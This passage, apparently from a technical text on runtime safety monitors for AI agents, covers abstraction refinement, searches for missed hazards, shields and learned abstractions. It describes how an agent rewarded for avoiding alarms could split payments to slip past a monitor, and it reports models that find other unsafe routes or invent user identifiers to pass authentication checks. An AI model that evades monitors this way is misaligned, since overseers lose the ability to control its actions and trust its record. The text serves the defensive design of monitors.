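It is still plausible that narrow rules do worse against more varied behaviour, and Zhang's correlation is some evidence for this. Zhang suggests predicting whether such a monitor will work by measuring entropy on 50 to 100 attacks before deployment. Zhang acknowledges that this would cover only natural attack behaviour, not an adversary who adapts to the test. The prediction is another average over a particular distribution, and both the entropy and the detection rate may change after the measurement if an agent's training rewards it for avoiding alarms.

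## How can missed hazards be found and the abstraction refined?

A designer can improve an abstraction by splitting a mixed bin, so that its safe and hazardous members get different descriptions. Mixed bins are hard to find because a real abstraction may have millions of bins. False alarms reveal some of the mixed ones, but missed hazards trigger no alarm, so the designer has to search for them.

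### Splitting bins to remove false alarms

The standard refinement method comes from model checking. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2000), in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, start with a coarse model of a hardware or software design, in which each abstract state stands for a bin of real states. The coarse model has a step from bin B to bin C if any real state in B can lead to any real state in C, so it over-approximates the design. A program then repeats three steps:

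1. Check the coarse model. If no path in it leads to a hazard, the real design is safe too, and the program stops.
2. If there is such a path, called a counterexample, try to follow it in the real design. If a real run can follow it to the end, report a genuine fault and stop.
3. Otherwise the counterexample is a false alarm. Find the bin where the real runs get stuck, split it, and return to step 1.

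Clarke and colleagues illustrate the split with a system of 12 numbered states grouped into four bins, A to D. Suppose bin D is hazardous and the coarse model contains the path A, B, C, D.

| Bin | Members | States that real runs reach along this path |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| B | 4, 5, 6 | 4, 5, 6 |
| C | 7, 8, 9 | 9 |
| D | 10, 11, 12 | none |

The coarse model has a step from C to D because state 7 leads there. But real runs reach only state 9 in bin C, and state 9 is a dead end. The program therefore splits C into {9} and {7, 8}. This removes the false alarm, because nothing in B leads to 7 or 8.

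State 8 could have gone into either new bin, since real runs never reach it and it doesn't lead to D. When there are many such states, it is hard to find the split with the fewest new bins. Clarke and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that solves it quickly for every large system. Their program groups states like 8 with states like 7. This may create more bins than necessary, but it always removes the false alarm.

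They tested the method on a Fujitsu multimedia processor, which they described in about 9,500 lines of code. Two existing model checkers could not verify the design. The new method finished after three rounds of refinement and found a bug that had gone unnoticed.

The same loop also works for the sound payment monitor, which holds back the café's third $10 bill. When a designer replays that day with the real amounts, the total is only $30, so the alarm is false. The bin "low, low, low" caused the false alarm, and splitting the low band at $100 removes it.

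### Why a missed hazard doesn't start the loop

The refinement loop depends on over-approximation. Every real hazard appears as a path in the coarse model, and refinement removes only paths that no real run can follow, so it never causes the monitor to miss a hazard.

If the coarse model lacks a step that the real system can take, the check in step 1 may find no path to a hazard. The program then has no counterexample to replay and no bin to split, so it stops and reports that the design is safe. This would happen with the robot shield that tests only the midpoint of each cell, because its coarse model contains no step over the edge. Likewise, the payment monitor based on averages raised no alarm when the agent paid Acme $390 ten times, so a designer who reviewed all of its alarms would not learn about those payments.

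One remedy is to make the abstraction sound first and refine it afterwards. For the payment monitor, this means counting every payment as the largest amount in its band, accepting more false alarms at first, and then splitting the bands to reduce false alarms. This isn't practical for many language-model agents, because nobody can list everything a message or a piece of code might do.

Some missed hazards are discovered when they cause harm. *Agents as Software* (2026) proposes drawing candidate rules from failed traces, human feedback, successful runs and documentation, and says people should review these rules before a monitor enforces them. Failed traces can reveal only hazards that have already occurred and been noticed.

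### Searching for two traces with the same record

A mixed bin contains a pair of traces *x* and *y* such that

α(*x*) = α(*y*), *x* ∈ H and *y* ∉ H

where H is again the set of hazardous traces. A computer can look for such a pair directly if it has a model of the system.

*Distributed Diagnosability Analysis with Petri Nets* (2015) describes a way to find faults that an observer could miss. The method combines two copies of the system model, one with the fault removed. When one copy takes a step the observer can see, the other must take a step with the same label, but hidden steps need no match. Any endless run of the combined model in which the fault occurs therefore gives two runs that look the same to the observer, only one of which is faulty.

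The combined model tracks pairs of states, so 1,000 states give at most a million pairs. The check can therefore be done in polynomial time, according to *Estimation and Verification of Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (2019). A method that instead tracked every set of states compatible with a record could need up to 2^1000 sets.

A constraint solver can do the same search without listing the states. For the record "low, low, low", give each trace its own three amounts in cents, all between 1 and 39,999, and ask for values that satisfy

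*a*₁ + *a*₂ + *a*₃ > 100,000

*b*₁ + *b*₂ + *b*₃ ≤ 100,000

The solver might return one day with three payments of $390 and another with three of $10. These two days differ only in the amounts, so the designer needs to keep more information about amounts in the record.

*Hyperproperty Verification as CHC Satisfiability* (2023) applies this approach to programs, using two copies of a program's variables. The steps of the two runs have to be matched sensibly. In the paper's example, the task is to prove that one run ends with a larger result than the other. If both runs advance one step at a time, their results start equal, then the result that should end up larger is smaller for a while before it overtakes the other. Agent traces pose a related problem when the abstraction drops events, because traces of different lengths can produce the same record. The two copies should then advance together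 only at events that reach the monitor.

A solver often searches only up to a chosen length, so finding no hazard doesn't rule one out in longer traces. For example, a search limited to two low payments would find no hazard if it takes three to exceed $1,000.

To find a miss in one monitor, the designer needs only one copy of the model and uses the solver to look for a hazardous trace that the monitor allows, such as ten low payments that total more than $1,000. The search for pairs is more useful for judging the abstraction itself, because a mixed bin means that no monitor with that abstraction can avoid both misses and false alarms. Both searches need a precise definition of the hazard. A spending limit is easy to define, but a solver can't search for harmful medical advice unless someone first defines it in terms the solver can check.

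### Searching with an optimizer

Some systems are too complicated to express as constraints but can run in a simulator. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, use reinforcement learning to look for failures in such systems. A searching agent controls the disturbances in the simulation, such as the other pilot's manoeuvres, and earns reward as follows:

| Event in the simulation | Reward for the searching agent |
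|---|---|
| It ends in a failure | a fixed bonus |
| It ends without a failure | minus the distance by which it missed one |
| Any other step | the logarithm of the disturbance's probability |

The distance lets the agent improve before it has found any failure, because nearer misses get higher rewards. The logarithms add up to the log-probability of the whole run, so among the failures the agent finds, the most likely one gets the highest reward.

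Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, the airliner system described earlier. They had only a compiled program, whose internal state they could not inspect, so the searching agent chose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator instead. In 100 encounters between two aircraft, it found 18 near collisions. The researchers chose starting positions that were likely to lead to trouble and then searched for the worst outcome, so this figure is not an accident rate. In one case, a pilot was instructed to climb, but the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilot responded. The pilot then climbed as instructed, from below the other aircraft.

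For the other 82 encounters, the researchers could not tell whether a near collision was impossible or the search had failed to find it.

They also developed a version that runs two systems in parallel with the same random seeds and rewards failures that occur in only one of them. They used it to compare ACAS X with its predecessor, TCAS. After refining a monitor, a designer could use the same method to check whether the refined monitor misses anything the original caught.

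This kind of search would probably find a hazard that the payment monitor based on averages misses. The distance to failure is the difference between $1,000 and the day's total. A searching agent that starts with ten payments of $50 gets closer to a failure whenever it raises one of them, and finds a miss once they total more than $1,000. A test that draws random payments from the company's records would rarely contain ten large ones in a row. Hazards such as deleting the wrong file have no obvious distance. Lee and colleagues note that the search can run without one, but a good distance can speed it up greatly.

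A search that prefers likely failures can miss hazards when the monitored system is a learning agent, because training can make unlikely behaviour common. Ten payments of $390 to one payee were very unlikely judging by the company's records, but they became common once they earned reward. A tester could replace the probability term with the reward the agent would earn, so that the search favours hazards that training would reinforce.

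### Making a grid finer until the collisions are real

Bak and Tran combined a grid with replays in the original system when they examined the neural networks for ACAS Xu. They rounded positions to 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees, which divided all possible near collisions into 1,267,200 cases. For each case, a program worked backwards second by second to check whether the rounded system could have reached it from outside the networks' range of about 60,760 feet.

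The program found such a path within a minute. Bak and Tran then ran the original system from the same starting point, without rounding, and the aircraft still came too close. So the coarse grid could find real failures. In one failure, an aircraft was already moving out of the other's path when the network turned it back.

They needed a finer grid when they restricted the aircraft's speed.

| Speed of the aircraft (feet per second) | Rounded system | Original system |
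|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1,200 | unsafe | near collisions confirmed by replay |
| 1,000 to 1,200 | proved safe in about 32 minutes | no proof |
| 950 to 1,000 | unsafe | near collision found at 964.1 after finer rounding |

If a path found in the rounded system turns out to be safe in the original, the method halves one of the three rounding steps and tries again. Bak and Tran prove that this process eventually either shows the rounded system is safe or finds a failure in the original.

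Even if the process ends with a safe rounded system, the original may still be unsafe, because the program runs the network on only one representative point in each cell and the network might give different advice elsewhere in the cell. The midpoint shield has the same problem. One solution is to install the rounding in the aircraft, so that the network receives only the values that the proof covers. Bak and Tran expect this to make the system's advice slightly worse. The proof would still assume perfect sensors and another aircraft that flies straight.

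They also compared their method with random simulation, in 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters each. When both aircraft stayed at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 near collisions on average. When they started at different altitudes, the average was 0.07, or about one in 21 million encounters. In those near collisions, the aircraft never flew faster than 343 feet per second, so random simulation found nothing close to the failure at 964.1 feet per second.

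### Refining the payment monitor

The next table shows how many equal payments each version of the payment monitor lets one payee receive in a day. The exact running total gives the numbers that the $1,000 rule permits.

| What the monitor counts | Payments of $10 | Payments of $100 | Payments of $390 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low payments at an assumed $100 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Low payments at the top of the band | 2 | 2 | 2 |
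| The same, with the low band split at $100 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Payments at the top of $50-wide bands | 20 | 6 | 2 |
| Exact running total | 100 | 10 | 2 |

Only the version in the top row misses hazards. Splitting the low band at $100 moves the false alarm for $10 payments from the third to the eleventh, but does nothing for payments of exactly $100, which still fall in the band up to $399.99. Narrower bands help more, but with $50-wide bands a $100 payment still counts as about $150, so the monitor allows six a day instead of ten. If all bands have width *w*, then after *n* payments

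true total ≤ counted total ≤ true total + *n* × *w*

The left side guarantees against misses for any band width. The right side limits false alarms, but the limit grows with the number of payments. Twenty payments of $10 total $200, but the monitor with $50 bands counts them as about $1,000.

The exact running total removes both errors and needs little memory. The monitor has to distinguish only 100,001 permitted totals, from zero to $1,000.00 in cents, instead of 10^15 possible combinations of three amounts. Unlike the bands, the total doesn't distinguish one payment of $400 from two payments of $200, but this does no harm because the rule treats them alike.

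Repeated splitting would end with a separate bin for each combination of amounts. It would not lead to the running total, because splitting never merges bins. A person finds the better abstraction by asking which quantity the rule depends on. The running total is exact only for this rule, and only if the earlier assumptions about payee names and blocked payments hold. A rule that allowed at most five payments a day would also need a count of payments.

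### Recording new fields

Splitting can use only the information that reaches the monitor. The payee-origin rule worked because it added a fact from the run's history that the tool's name does not contain.

A new field can summarise data without exposing all of it. In Ferrando's example, the monitor can receive an approval as a yes or no, without the credential behind it, if a trusted component has checked that credential. Similarly, a rule about where a report goes may need only the label "inside the company" or "outside", not the address. If the agent handles several tasks at once, the record also needs to identify the task, or an approval for one could appear to cover another.

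Ferrando warns that every change to the abstraction requires a new check that the monitor can still distinguish the cases its rule depends on. For example, a designer who stops recording a routine event to make room for a new field may make expired approvals look recent again.

### Choosing better coordinates

In a continuous space, the designer can keep the same information but divide it along different lines. Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation*, did this for the bouncing ball. Their earlier grid used height and velocity. While the ball is in free fall, both change constantly, so the ball moves diagonally through many cells. Its mechanical energy stays the same:

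*E* = *mgp* + ½*mv*²

where *m* is the ball's mass, *g* is gravity, *p* is height and *v* is velocity. On a grid of energy and velocity, the falling ball stays in one row, and much larger cells are precise enough.

| System | Original coordinates | New coordinates | Cells | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | height and velocity | energy and velocity | 520,000 to 650 | 19 minutes to 1.3 seconds |
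| Satellite avoiding obstacles | horizontal and vertical position | angle and distance from the centre | 176,400 to 27,300 | 2 min 41 s to 10 s |
| Pole balanced on a cart | angle and rate of turn | angle and distance from a fitted curve | 900 to 400 | 0.5 to 0.2 seconds |

The choice of coordinates can also make the abstraction worse. With energy and height as coordinates, the shield marked every cell as unsafe. Those two values give the ball's speed but not its direction, so each cell mixed states where the ball was rising with states where it was falling.

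For the ball and the satellite, the researchers knew enough physics to choose the coordinates. For the pole, they ran a coarse calculation for only three steps, looked at the shape of the boundary between safe and unsafe states, and fitted a curve to it. They have not yet turned this into a general method.

Brorholt and colleagues prove that a shield that is sound in the new coordinates is also sound in the original ones. But their program still finds the steps between cells by sampling, so the shields in the table don't have a full guarantee. The change of coordinates makes the grid smaller, which leaves more time for the rigorous calculation that took 41 hours on the original grid.

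The running total is a similar change for payments. It replaces a list of amounts with the one number that the limit depends on.

### Sending undecided cases to a costlier check

A monitor can keep its coarse abstraction and look more closely only when it is undecided. For example, when the two running totals of the sound payment monitor leave a case open, it could look up the exact amounts in the bank's records. If the quick check takes time *t*₁, the slow one takes *t*₂, and a share *p* of the calls are undecided, then

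average delay = *t*₁ + *p* × *t*₂

With a three-second lookup for 2% of payments, the slow check adds 0.06 seconds on average.

*Think Before You Act* (2026) describes agent systems that divide the work similarly. In JevAct, a language model proposes actions, and a separate decision model verifies selected ones before they take effect. ToolFence combines fixed authorisation rules with a judge that can grant further permissions.

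The combination misses no hazards only if both checks are sound. If a language model decides the unclear cases, its errors can let hazards through. The slow check also never receives cases that the quick check has wrongly cleared. For example, the payment monitor based on averages would clear all ten payments of $390, so even a perfect slow check would not catch them.

### Learning the abstraction from agent traces

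In *TriCEGAR*, Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues (2026) try to automate the choice of abstraction for software agents. Koohestani's earlier system, AgentGuard, needed a person to define the abstract states. TriCEGAR learns a tree of yes-or-no questions, such as "has the agent written any files?", from recorded traces. Each path through the tree ends in one abstract state. TriCEGAR then counts the steps between these states, as ProbGuard does, and calculates bounds on the probability of success or failure.

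To choose a question, TriCEGAR measures how much the answer helps to predict the agent's next tool:

gain = *H*(next tool) − Σ (share of states with this answer) × *H*(next tool, given this answer)

where *H* is entropy and the sum covers the answers yes and no. Suppose half of the recorded states come just before the agent reads a file and half just before it writes one. The entropy is 1 bit, and a question that separates the two groups perfectly has a gain of 1 bit.

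Traces already record the next tool, so nobody has to label them. But a question that predicts the next tool well doesn't necessarily separate safe states from hazardous ones. For example, 100 states might all come just before `send_money`. In 90 of them, the account number came from the company's payment history, and in 10 it came from a stranger's email. The next tool is the same in every case, so the entropy is already zero and no question has any information gain. The tree therefore leaves all 100 states in one bin. It might still separate reading from writing in a folder where both are harmless.

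Koohestani and colleagues mention an alternative: choosing questions that predict whether the run will break a rule. This would target mixed bins directly, but it requires recorded violations, and it can't learn about a kind of violation that the traces don't contain.

Koohestani and colleagues tested TriCEGAR on a simple file-handling agent, using 1,000 normal traces of randomised reads and writes and 1,000 altered test traces. The alterations included very long or short runs, unusual ratios of reads to writes, and malformed file paths. TriCEGAR flagged runs to which its model assigned a low probability. It detected the unusual lengths and ratios, but it also produced many false positives for the ratios. They report no rates. They suggest that some abstract states were too broad, which refinement is meant to fix, but they had not yet built the refinement loop.

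The test also measured how well the system detects unusual behaviour, which is different from hazardous behaviour. An agent that pays a thief after the usual sequence of calls may look normal, and an honest agent with a long list of files may look unusual.

Another problem is that TriCEGAR treats steps missing from the traces as impossible. Koohestani and colleagues consider this suitable for detecting anomalies, since the model should reflect only observed behaviour. However, a safety proof that relies on this assumption is unsound. If no recorded agent ever paid into an account whose number came from a stranger's email, the model contains no such step, and a check for that hazard passes. Koohestani and colleagues acknowledge that a successful check covers only the observed traces.

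TriCEGAR's planned refinement loop could remove correct warnings. In the method of Clarke and colleagues, a counterexample is false if no run of the complete model can follow it. TriCEGAR would check only the runs in its log. Suppose some traces show an agent that reads a stranger's email and then summarises it, and others show an agent that reads an invoice and then pays it. If the abstraction puts both kinds of message in one bin, the model contains a path from the stranger's email to a payment. No recorded trace follows that path, so the loop would treat a warning about it as false and split the bin to remove the path. The agent might still take that path later.

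### How far refinement can go

Each new yes-or-no field can double the number of bins, so 20 fields can produce more than a million. A monitor with fixed rules doesn't have to store them all, but one that estimates risks from data needs traces for each bin it uses, and a thousand traces would leave almost all of a million bins empty. TriCEGAR proposes limits on the size of the tree, partly because a very detailed tree may fit noise in the data.

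The refinement loop of Clarke and colleagues always ends, because their systems have finitely many states and every bin contains at least one. In a continuous system, the loop may never end. On the dry platform, the robot's 2.4 m move is safe from 2.4 m or further and unsafe from anywhere closer. Halving the cell that spans 2 m to 3 m leaves one mixed cell, halving that cell leaves another, and so on forever, because no cell boundary falls on 2.4 m. This doesn't matter much here, because after ten halvings the mixed cell is about a millimetre wide, and the shield can forbid the move there and stop refining.

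Text has no comparable scale for measuring whether the undecided part is shrinking. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) lists unbounded data in actions among the features that distinguish agents from the programs in classical enforcement theory. A designer can keep adding categories of email indefinitely without knowing whether the remaining mixed bins are becoming less dangerous.

An agent may also adapt faster than people can refine its monitor. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that models find other unsafe routes after a monitor blocks a direct violation, and invent user identifiers to get past authentication checks. Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded runs and left this kind of adaptation to future work.

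The payment company could easily fall into this pattern. After it discovers the ten payments of $390, it splits the low band at $200. Payments from $200 up to $400 now count as $400, and smaller ones, which average less than $50 in its records, count as $50. The old trick now fails at the third payment. But if the agent continues to learn, it may find that twenty payments of $195 count as exactly $1,000 and settle the same $3,900 invoice. The company has fixed the example it found but left the same kind of gap in the new band. Counting the smaller payments as $200 would close that gap but cause more false alarms. The company could then narrow the bands at its own pace.
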